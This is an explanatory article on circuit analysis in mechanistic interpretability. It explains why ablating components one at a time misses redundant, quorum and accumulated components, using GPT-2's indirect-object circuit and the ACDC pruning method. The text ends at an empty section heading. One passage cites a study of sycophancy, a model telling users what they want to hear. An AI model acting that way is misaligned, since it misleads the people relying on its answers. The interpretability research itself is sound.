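# Circuit components that are necessary together but dispensable one at a time

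## Circuits, ablation and the one-at-a-time necessity test

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. They often look for a circuit, a small set of parts that they claim produces a particular behaviour. To decide whether a part belongs in the circuit, they commonly remove only that part and measure how much worse the network does. If the network does about as well as before, they leave the part out of the circuit. This works poorly when several parts can do the same job, because removing any one of them changes very little.

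The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, of a kind known as name movers, write that name into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one at 2.57 on a logarithmic scale, and the direct contribution of the three heads at 2.52. Removing all three lowered the preference only to 2.29, a much smaller drop than their direct contribution would suggest. The odds in favour of the right name fell from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

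### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream for each token's position. Each part of the network reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of everything the parts have added. After a rescaling step, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

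Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) write information at each position in the text. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately, so only heads can move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for 144 heads in all. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

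A component here is any part that one can remove separately: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron inside an MLP, a learned feature, or an edge, which is the connection that carries one part's output to another.

### The indirect object task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built it in *Interpretability in the Wild* from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Each prompt mentions two people and then repeats one of them, the subject (S). The correct next word is the other person's name, the indirect object (IO). A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

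Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Gong and colleagues' starting figure is lower because they wrote their own prompts. The model does less well on other measures. The right name received an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because its measure requires more than ranking the right name above the wrong one. The margin is useful because it isolates the choice between the two names from everything else the model might say.

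Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour backwards from the output and found 26 heads in seven groups. The table lists them roughly in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and mark the name as repeated |
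| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Look at "Mary" and copy it into the answer |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Look at the names too, but push down the logit of the name they attend to |
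| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little at first, and take over when the name movers are gone |

The evidence for the name movers is good. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. All three also passed a test of whether a head copies the name it attends to more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers are more puzzling, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge and so avoid large losses when it is wrong.

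Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Each kind of head seemed to come in several copies, so they removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The margin dropped by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to write the answer directly and kept eight, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the subject. Gong and colleagues later found that the eight heads' combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. But the contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, shifts slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the documented backups account for only about half of the total change among the remaining heads. Wang and colleagues guess that models develop backups because of dropout, a training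 method that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

### Ablation

Removing a component from a trained network, called ablation, means replacing its output, since later parts still need an input. The three common forms of ablation differ in what replaces the output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the easiest kind of ablation to carry out, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later components may depend on the average output as a fixed offset, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

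Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name repeats. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, taking a separate mean for each template to preserve the grammar.

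Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another prompt. This also preserves what the prompts share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. The other prompt may be drawn at random or be a copy of the original with the crucial words changed. Resampling from a changed copy is also called noising, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends it over zero and mean ablation, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its ordinary states. A single draw is weak evidence, so one has to average over many. The result still differs from mean ablation because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. In a nonlinear network, the effect of the average activation can differ from the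 average of the effects.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can hurt performance. It deletes information that the model needed, and it may also insert false information that distorts the computation in later parts, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. For the median head or MLP on IOI, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If they are right about the cause, most of the damage that the standard methods measure for a typical component comes from the replacement value, not from the loss of the component's information.

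An ablation can also go wrong because of a simple coding error. GPT-2's code places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side and then multiplies them by a single matrix, which mixes them. Ablating one head therefore requires zeroing its slice before the multiplication. Zeroing a head-sized slice afterwards removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports this mistake in an existing implementation.

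### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

A circuit claim is the claim that a set of components C is responsible for a behaviour of the model M. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use the term "circuit hypothesis" for the general idea behind such claims, that models carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks. Ablation makes a circuit claim testable, because ablating everything outside C leaves only the circuit running. F(C) is the average behaviour score, here the logit margin, when only C is running, and F(M) is the score of the whole model. A backslash stands for removal, so F(M \ K) is the model's score after the set K is ablated.

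Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues measure it by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which is 0.46 for their 26 heads, or 13% of the model's margin.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model runs two identical subcircuits in parallel, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either succeeds. Then C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. To catch the omission, Wang and colleagues require completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

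|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. In other words, circuit and model should respond alike to the same ablation. Taking C = C₁ and K = C₁ exposes the problem at once, since nothing is left of the circuit while the model carries on with C₂.

The worry also applies beyond toy models. Wang and colleagues tried a naive circuit without any backup or negative heads, and its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of their full circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the circuit without the backups. Random ablations and ablations of whole groups revealed that the naive circuit was incomplete. The full circuit held up under those tests but not under a greedy search for bad subsets, which pushed its incompleteness score as high as 3.09. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody checks them all. Shi and colleagues propose a test that avoids the search. They knock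 the entire circuit out of the model and test whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the original model's. If the two are still related, the circuit has missed something.

Minimality is the demand that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. For Wang and colleagues, a component v has earned its place if there is some set K of other circuit members for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

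is large, that is, if v matters once K is out of the way. Shi and colleagues drop the K. They count an edge as unnecessary if removing it alone does not significantly change the circuit's performance. The two definitions can give opposite verdicts on a backup component.

### The test and what follows from it

The one-at-a-time necessity test is the simplest use of all this. Ablate a component c in the otherwise intact model and compute the damage,

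d(c) = F(M) − F(M \ {c}).

The rule discards c if d(c) < τ, where τ is a chosen removal threshold. Li and Janson define a component's importance in the same way, except that they measure the rise in loss rather than the fall in score. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a well-known algorithm for finding circuits automatically, applies a version of the rule to edges. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) summarises ACDC as pruning an edge if patching it changes the task metric by less than a threshold. Counting changes in either direction is better than using signed damage, because the signed version discards any component whose removal improves the score. It would discard both negative name movers, even though they plainly take part in the computation.

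If d(c) is below τ, one can conclude that the model can do without c on these prompts, by this measure of success, with this kind of replacement, and *while everything else is in place*. The last condition is easy to forget when testing components one at a time, but it means that components with low individual damage may not be dispensable as a group. Suppose a behaviour scores 1 if at least one of components a and b is present, and 0 if both are missing. Then d(a) = 0 and d(b) = 0, yet removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. A stricter τ doesn't help, since both components fall below any positive threshold.

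One might hope to spot b by some other sign in the intact model, such as its activity or the sensitivity of the output to small changes in it. Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail too. In their construction a primary path has state q, equal to 1 when the path is present and 0 when it is removed, and the strength of the answer is

q + (1 − q)·b,

where b is the activity of a backup, 1 normally and 0 under ablation. A third component, n, is just as active as b but does not enter the formula. With q = 1 the answer has strength 1 whatever b does, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. So b and n agree in their activity, their gradient and their single ablation effect, which is zero. Set q to 0 and they differ completely: the answer now depends on b alone, and n still does nothing. Real backups are seldom so perfectly dormant (the eight in GPT-2 small do contribute something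 from the start), but the construction shows that the difficulty is not a matter of measuring single effects more precisely.

Wang and colleagues found another likely instance in the same model's MLPs, which they otherwise left out of their analysis. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the margin. Removing any one of the other eleven does little, so a one-at-a-time test with a moderate threshold would discard them all. When they removed all eleven together, the margin fell to −1.1 and the model preferred the wrong name. It is less clear what this shows about IOI, because replacing eleven of twelve MLP layers with averages is drastic enough that it might ruin the model's handling of names, or of English, even if those layers have no special role in the task.

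## How the effect of removing a set differs from the sum of single effects

Single effects do not determine what happens when several components go at once, so one has to define damage for sets as well. For any set A of components, let

d(A) = F(M) − F(M \ A).

Removing nothing does no damage, so d(∅) = 0. For short, d(a, b) is the damage from removing a and b together.

Damage is additive on a set if the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. It is superadditive if the joint effect is larger, and subadditive if it is smaller.

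Gong and colleagues report effects on the IOI task that are slightly subadditive within two groups of heads but superadditive when both groups are removed. The single effects summed to 0.30 for the three name movers and 0.37 for the eight backup heads, while the joint effects were 0.28 and 0.30. But removing all eleven heads together lowered the margin by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their single effects, 0.67. Removing a random set of the same size had a roughly additive effect. The excess damage must therefore come from an interaction between the two groups, not within either one.

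### Splitting the joint effect into interactions

For two components, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained:

I(a, b) = d(a, b) − d(a) − d(b).

The interaction is also the amount by which b's effect grows once a is removed, since d(a, b) − d(a) is the extra damage from removing b after a. The formula is symmetric, so a's effect grows by the same amount once b is removed. The formula can be applied to two groups by treating each group as a single component. For the name movers and their backups, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect.

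With three components, the joint effect may still differ from what the single effects and the three pairs add up to. The remainder is a third-order interaction:

I(a, b, c) = d(a, b, c) − I(a, b) − I(a, c) − I(b, c) − d(a) − d(b) − d(c).

Larger sets work the same way. The interaction of a set T is whatever remains of d(T) after one subtracts the interactions of all its smaller non-empty subsets, where the "interaction" of a single component is just its single effect. In terms of damage alone, this is an alternating sum,

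I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · d(A), over all subsets A of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T, also called the order of the interaction. Adding everything back up recovers the joint effect of any set S:

d(S) = Σ I(T), over all non-empty subsets T of S.

This is the Möbius decomposition, a standard tool from combinatorics. Gong and colleagues apply it to the model's whole list of logits, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for heads whose outputs are replaced with those from another prompt. The decomposition holds for any function on sets that gives zero for the empty set, so it assumes nothing about the network. For the same reason, it only identifies which sets have non-additive effects and can't by itself explain why.

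Measuring the joint effect of every set takes many ablations, because n components have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measured all 1,024 subsets of ten GPT-2 heads, but nobody could do the same for all 144 heads. The pairs alone would take 10,296 joint ablations, and there are about 481 million sets of five.

### Four structures worked by hand

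The small invented examples below illustrate what the interactions mean. In each, the score is 1 with nothing removed and 0 when the behaviour is completely lost.

In the OR of two from the previous section, d(a) = d(b) = 0 and d(a, b) = 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had held fire, so both soldiers look innocent when each is considered separately.

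In an AND of two components, the behaviour needs both, so removing either one gives d(a) = d(b) = 1. Removing both also gives d(a, b) = 1, because the first removal already eliminates the behaviour. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It is negative because adding the single effects counts the same loss twice.

Now suppose fifty parts each add 0.02 to the score. Removing any k of them lowers the score by 0.02k, so the interaction for a pair is 0.04 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, and all higher interactions are also zero. Removing all fifty still lowers the score by 1. With a removal threshold of τ = 0.05, the one-at-a-time test discards all fifty.

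The last example is a quorum, in which the behaviour survives as long as any four of eight components remain. Removing up to four components does no damage, and removing a fifth destroys the behaviour. The effect of removing any one component is therefore zero. The interactions of order two, three and four are also zero, because every term in their alternating sums is zero. The first nonzero interactions are of order five. Removing five components does damage 1, and removing any smaller subset of them does damage 0, so the interaction of the five is +1.

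There are 56 such sets of five, so if there were no higher-order interactions, removing all eight components would do damage of 56. The higher orders correct this overcount. A set of six contains six sets of five, so its interaction is 1 − 6 = −5, and there are 28 of these. By the same subtraction, each of the eight sets of seven has an interaction of +15, and the full set of eight has −35. The total is 56 − 140 + 120 − 35 = 1, which matches the damage from removing all eight. The sign of one high-order interaction can mislead if interpreted in isolation, because whether damage on a set is superadditive depends on the sum of all its interactions of order two and above. Here that sum is +1, even though the largest single interaction in magnitude is −35.

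| Structure | Each single effect | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Damage | Does a one-at-a-time test with τ = 0.05 discard the members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 0 | 0 | 1 | Superadditive | Yes |
| AND of two | 1 | 2 | 1 | Subadditive | No |
| Sum of fifty parts | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | Additive | Yes |
| Quorum of four out of eight | 0 | 0 | 1 | Superadditive | Yes |

OR and AND are the two extremes of a quorum, since an OR needs only one of its n members and an AND needs all n. A search over pairs misses even an OR of three. Removing any two members has no effect, so every pair interaction is zero, and only the third-order interaction, which is +1, reveals the group.

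### Three routes to joint necessity

The table shows three ways a set can be jointly necessary although each member looks dispensable. The members may be redundant, as in the OR. Their small contributions may add up, as in the sum, or the behaviour may need a minimum number of them.

Superadditive damage indicates redundancy or a quorum, but it does not reveal accumulation, because removing the fifty parts together does exactly the damage that their single effects predict. The discarding rule fails in that case because it compares each effect with τ separately. Summing the single effects, if they were kept, corrects the mistake. If damage is additive, removing n discarded components together does less than nτ of damage. With interactions there is no such limit, and summing doesn't help with the OR or the quorum because their single effects are all zero.

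A quorum is also harder to identify than an OR of two. In the example, any five of the eight components form a jointly necessary set, so there are 56 smallest necessary sets, which overlap, and no component belongs to all of them. Removing pairs, triples or even groups of four does no damage, so someone who stops there may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the eight components play no part in the behaviour.

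Single removal always detects a pure AND, because removing any member does the full damage. But an AND inside an OR is easy to miss. Suppose the behaviour needs either c, or a and b together. Removing c alone has no effect, and neither does removing a, b or both while c is present. Once c is gone, removing either a or b has an effect of 1, as in an ordinary AND. The two identical subcircuits in the previous section can have this form, with every component of C₁ essential to C₁ but not to the model.

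Superadditive damage is typical of components that can replace each other, although "superadditive" sounds like cooperation. The sign is reversed in papers that measure what components contribute when added instead of the damage from removing them. Aghilar and colleagues call a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy, and an OR of two components scores −1 on their scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both conventions. Their interaction among several patched components has the same sign as I(T) here, but their interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it has the opposite sign, so a negative value of the latter suggests redundancy.

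### Restoring components instead of removing them

One can also start with the whole group ablated and restore one component at a time. Single restorations reveal an OR and hide an AND, the reverse of single ablations. In an OR of two, restoring either component brings the score from 0 back to 1, so both now look important. In an AND of two, restoring one component does nothing because the other is still missing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to sort the connections in real circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate is a sum.

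Restoring single components does not solve the other two problems. Restoring one of the fifty parts recovers 0.02, which is as far below the threshold as before. In the quorum, restoring components has no effect until the fourth is restored. Chen and colleagues conclude that both directions recover ADDER gates, but they describe each input to these gates as contributing significantly, which is not the case when many tiny contributions accumulate.

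Aghilar and colleagues describe a predictor for which adding and removing information give opposite results. It outputs whether the number of ones among three random bits is odd, which can't be guessed better than chance without knowing all three. If one starts with no information and adds bits, all the single gains and pair interactions are zero, and only the three-way interaction is nonzero. If one starts with full information, losing any one bit reduces the predictor to guessing, so the three bits look like an AND and can all be found by removing one at a time.

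### How these structures arise in a transformer

Duplicated heads are the most direct source of an OR. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples in the prompt. The trained model was right 99.99% of the time, and all eight heads in its second layer acted as induction heads to some degree. Removing any one head except the strongest made almost no difference. Accuracy was still around 98% when they removed only the strongest head, and also when they removed the other seven and kept the strongest. The strongest head and the other seven as a group are therefore close to an OR, because the model works almost as well with either one alone.

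Singh and colleagues' networks developed spare heads without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Networks they trained with just one working head in the second layer also learned the task, but more slowly. This suggests that the extra heads may help with learning, even if they are hardly necessary once training ends.

An AND arises most simply when one component, b, reads the output of another, a. If b copies a's output into the answer and does nothing else, removing either one loses the same information. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads depend in this way on the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of those earlier heads, and every interaction was negative. But most real pairs are far from a perfect AND, and the interactions ranged from −0.503 to −0.004.

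Subadditive damage does not prove that components work in series. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) sorted heads into communities and removed parts of the one that contained the main induction heads. It found that in four models, the damage from removing five induction heads plus the damage from removing the rest of the community was well over the damage from removing the whole community. The two parts might feed each other, or removing either one might already cause most of the possible damage.

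Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating more heads in GPT-2 small can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by about 4.8, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the margin while the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone. In the four toy structures, removing more components never reduces the damage.

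Effects accumulate easily in a transformer because each component adds its output to the residual stream. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an "additive motif" in how models recall facts, in which several separate mechanisms each contribute to the right answer. None is sufficient alone, but their sum is much more reliable. Such contributions can be spread across many heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) ablated each of a model's 448 heads in turn and measured the model's preference for an option carrying a particular name over the option that fitted a description. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for 29% of the summed positive effect and the top twenty for 44%, so more than half came from the remaining heads. Because the heads were ablated one at a time, these results show that the behaviour is spread out but do not show whether the heads interact.

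Components that do not feed into one another can interact only through a later nonlinear step. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a related result for one component and everything that bypasses it, and link the size of the interaction to the curvature of the later computation. Two nonlinear steps matter especially in transformers: the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, and normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the next component uses it.

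Edin and colleagues show how softmax can create an OR inside a single head. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing the first position's score shifts its weight to the second position, which carries the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both scores are removed and the weight moves to the third position. Zeroing the weights after the softmax doesn't redistribute them, so each removal lowers the output by 0.5 and removing both lowers it by 1, the sum of the single effects. The same two positions can therefore look redundant or additive, depending on whether one intervenes before or after the softmax.

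Normalisation can have a similar effect. Suppose that two components each write 2 units in the direction of the right answer, that the rest of the stream has length 1 at right angles to it, and that normalisation divides everything by the total length. The answer then has strength 4/√17, or 0.97. Removing one component reduces it to 2/√5, or 0.89, and removing both reduces it to 0. Each single effect is therefore only about 0.08, while the joint effect is 0.97, even though the components' outputs add. If the rest of the stream has length 20, the single effects are about 0.097 each and the joint effect is 0.196, which is close to their sum. Normalisation therefore matters more when the components supply a larger share of the stream. It explains little of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation scale fixed, the backup heads retained 81% of the growth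 in their effects that follows removal of the name movers.

The choice of score can introduce a nonlinearity of its own. If fifty heads each add 0.2 to the margin between two possible answers, the margin is 10, and removing heads reduces it additively. Removing 25 heads lowers the probability of the right answer by less than one percentage point, but removing all fifty lowers it by 50. If other components push the margin down by 5 and the score is accuracy, the sum becomes a threshold, and the model stays right as long as at least 26 of the fifty heads remain. This may be why Singh and colleagues can call their induction heads additive although the accuracy figures look like an OR. The heads' contributions can add up in the logits while accuracy stays near its ceiling.

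The same caution applies to KL divergence, a common measure of how much an ablation changes a model's output probabilities. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used it to study three kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one kind, the effect of removing the top ten heads together was 0.963 times the sum of their single effects. For the other two, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.48, which the paper takes as a sign that the heads depend on each other.

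That may be right, but KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Two heads that shift the logits equally and in the same direction therefore produce four times the divergence of one, or twice the sum of their single effects, even if they do not interact. For ten shifts of equal size, ratios of 1.27 and 1.48 would need an average cosine similarity of only about 0.03 and 0.05, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Ratios this close to 1 are thus weak evidence of dependence. Repeating the comparison on the logits themselves would help distinguish the two explanations.

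## Why rankings and greedy pruning discard these components

Researchers usually choose a circuit without measuring how its components interact. They rank components by their individual effects or by quick estimates of those effects, delete them one after another, or train a mask that switches them on and off. All four procedures can discard members of a jointly necessary set, but they don't all discard the same ones. The OR, the sum of fifty parts and the quorum from the previous section are small enough that we can work out exactly what each procedure keeps.

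### Ranking by single effects

The simplest procedure measures each component's single effect in the intact model and keeps the components whose effect reaches the threshold τ. At τ = 0.05, as in the earlier table, it discards every member of the OR, the sum and the quorum. It also discards every member of the sum at 0.03 and of the quorum at 0.1, the thresholds used here.

Some researchers keep the k highest-ranked components instead of setting a threshold. With a large enough k, this keeps every part of the sum, since parts worth 0.02 still rank above components that do nothing. But it doesn't reliably keep the members of the OR or the quorum, because they tie at zero with every irrelevant component in the network, and measurement noise determines which of them are selected.

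### Ranking by gradient estimates

GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges, and measuring each one's effect takes a separate ablation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating all the effects from a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes. For a component c, the estimated damage from replacing its output is

(c(x) − c(x′)) · ∂F/∂c,

where c(x) is its output on the original prompt, c(x′) its output on a corrupted prompt, and ∂F/∂c the gradient of the score in the original run. EAP applies the same idea to edges. The estimate is exact if the score is a linear function of the output.

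Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a ranking of this kind on an OR. They built a one-layer transformer with two heads, whose outputs x and y feed an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0. With both heads on, the quantity inside the ReLU is −1. A small change in x or y leaves it negative, so both gradients are zero, and the ranking kept neither head.

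Each head's gradient is zero here, and ablating either head alone also has no effect. The resulting ranking can be the reverse of what joint removal would suggest. Suppose a third component adds 0.01 to the score independently of the two heads. It has a positive gradient and ranks above both of them, although removing the two heads together lowers the score a hundred times as much as removing the third component.

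A refinement called EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points on the path from the corrupted prompt to the original one. Suppose x and y in the OR rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, while the heads' sum is below 1, and 0 for the second half. Each head therefore scores 0.5, and pruning keeps both at any threshold up to 0.5.

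EAP-IG can also distinguish Gong and colleagues' dormant backup b from the irrelevant component n, which single ablation and ordinary gradients can't do. If the corrupted prompt switches off both the primary path and b, b scores 0.5 and n scores 0. But if b is equally active on both prompts, b also scores 0 because c(x) − c(x′) is zero.

Averaging the gradient along the path doesn't help with the sum, because the gradient is the same everywhere and each part still scores 0.02. In the quorum, the score jumps abruptly, so the jump must be smoothed for a gradient to exist there. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the members' total activity rises from 3 to 4. The total runs from 0 to 8 along the path, so the gradient is 1 for an eighth of the path and 0 elsewhere. Each member then scores 0.125, just above the threshold of 0.1. But five evenly spaced points can all miss that eighth of the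 path.

Experiments on real tasks suggest that evaluating gradients at points other than the original prompt helps. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a baseline that used only the clean and corrupted inputs clearly outperformed EAP, and EAP-IG beat this baseline on just one of six tasks. A more elaborate path can do worse. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared EAP-IG with EAP-GP, a variant that adapts the path to avoid regions where the gradient vanishes. On the IOI task, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP in a normally trained model, and EAP-GP also did worse in an adversarially trained one.

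Edin and colleagues instead correct the gradient itself. Their example attention head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions carrying the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. The gradient for a position's attention score is its weight times the difference between its value and the head's output, which for each of the first two positions is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Their correction computes this gradient with a flatter softmax but leaves the forward run unchanged. If the flatter weights were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the output would be 0.8, and the first two positions would each have a gradient of 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08. This correction addresses redundancy inside one softmax, but it would not help with the two heads in Conmy and colleagues' OR, where the flat region is in the MLP.

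### Deleting one edge after another

ACDC measures each edge's effect in what remains of the model, so earlier deletions affect later ones. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries to remove the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal with its value on a corrupted prompt. Let H be the circuit that remains at some point, and D(H) the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. ACDC deletes an edge e if

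D(H \ {e}) − D(H) < τ.

In other words, it deletes the edge if doing so raises the divergence from the full model by less than τ.

The examples work the same way, with damage in place of divergence. In the OR, deleting the first member adds no damage. Deleting the second, now the only one left, would add 1, so ACDC keeps it. In the quorum, the first four deletions add no damage and the fifth would add 1, so four members remain. In the sum, each deletion adds 0.02, however many parts have already been deleted. This is below the threshold of 0.03, so ACDC deletes all fifty parts and the behaviour is lost.

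ACDC can lose the sum because its rule limits each increase in divergence and never the total. The full graph has a divergence of 0 from itself. Each deletion adds less than τ, and a rejected deletion adds nothing. After m deletions, therefore,

D(H) < mτ.

The rule by itself guarantees nothing tighter than this bound. The bound is usually very loose, because many deletions leave the divergence unchanged or even reduce it, but the bound grows with the size of the graph. The table gives three published runs. Two come from Conmy and colleagues, who studied a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The third comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Pythia-1.4b, an open language model, copies a token from earlier in a sequence.

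| Run | Edges in the graph | Edges kept | τ | Bound mτ | Reported divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation, lower threshold | 1,377 | 258 | 0.005 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| Python documentation, higher threshold | 1,377 | 34 | 0.095 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Copying in Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | about 2,100 | 0.00063 | about 50 | 0.50 |

The actual divergences are far below the bounds but far above the thresholds. In the Pythia run, the divergence is about 800 times τ. If the full model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.50 would mean that the circuit gave it 61%. In the second run, the full model scored the right variable name an average of 0.48 logits above a wrong one, whereas the circuit scored it 1.7 logits below. A hand-built circuit of similar size did about as badly, so the problem isn't unique to ACDC. Even so, a small τ is weak evidence of how well the final circuit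 works.

Unlike signed damage, KL divergence can also register the removal of a component that suppresses the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit margin on the IOI task, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold. With KL divergence it found them, but only at very small thresholds and along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. This may be partly because errors cancel. Once earlier deletions have weakened the right answer, deleting a negative head strengthens it again and can bring the circuit closer to the full model. ACDC deletes any edge whose removal lowers the divergence.

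### Capping the total instead

An obvious repair is to delete an edge only if the total divergence stays below a cap T:

D(H \ {e}) < T.

The final divergence is then below T no matter how many edges are removed. With a cap of 0.03, the sum loses one part and keeps the other 49. The OR still keeps one member and the quorum four, because deleting redundant members adds no divergence under either rule. A cap therefore prevents many small losses from accumulating, but it doesn't prevent the removal of redundant members.

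Once some deletions have used up most of the allowance, however, the procedure has to keep later components that matter less than those it has already deleted. Suppose deleting the first component tested changes the metric by 0.025, and deleting any of the others changes it by 0.01. A cap of 0.03 on the total change would delete the first component, which is the most important, and keep the rest. ACDC's rule with τ = 0.02 would keep the first and delete all the others.

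*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) applies a capped rule to a small transformer that predicts radar readings from recordings of a person walking. The score measures how well the model follows the Doppler law, which relates the frequency of a radar echo to the speed of the object. The intact model scores 0.988, and the strictest circuit must recover at least 90% of that, so it can lose at most about 0.099. The search adds components until the circuit meets this target, then prunes those it can spare. The resulting circuit has nine of the model's 18 components and loses 0.09. Adding components first doesn't ensure that both members of an OR are kept, because once one has restored the behaviour, adding the other brings no further gain.

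The two rules are easy to confuse. Bayat Makou and colleagues write ACDC's condition as a limit on the total divergence, but they report divergences about 150 to 1,150 times their thresholds, so their software presumably applied the incremental rule. Readers should check that a paper's reported divergence is below τ before treating τ as a limit on the circuit's total error.

### The order of deletion

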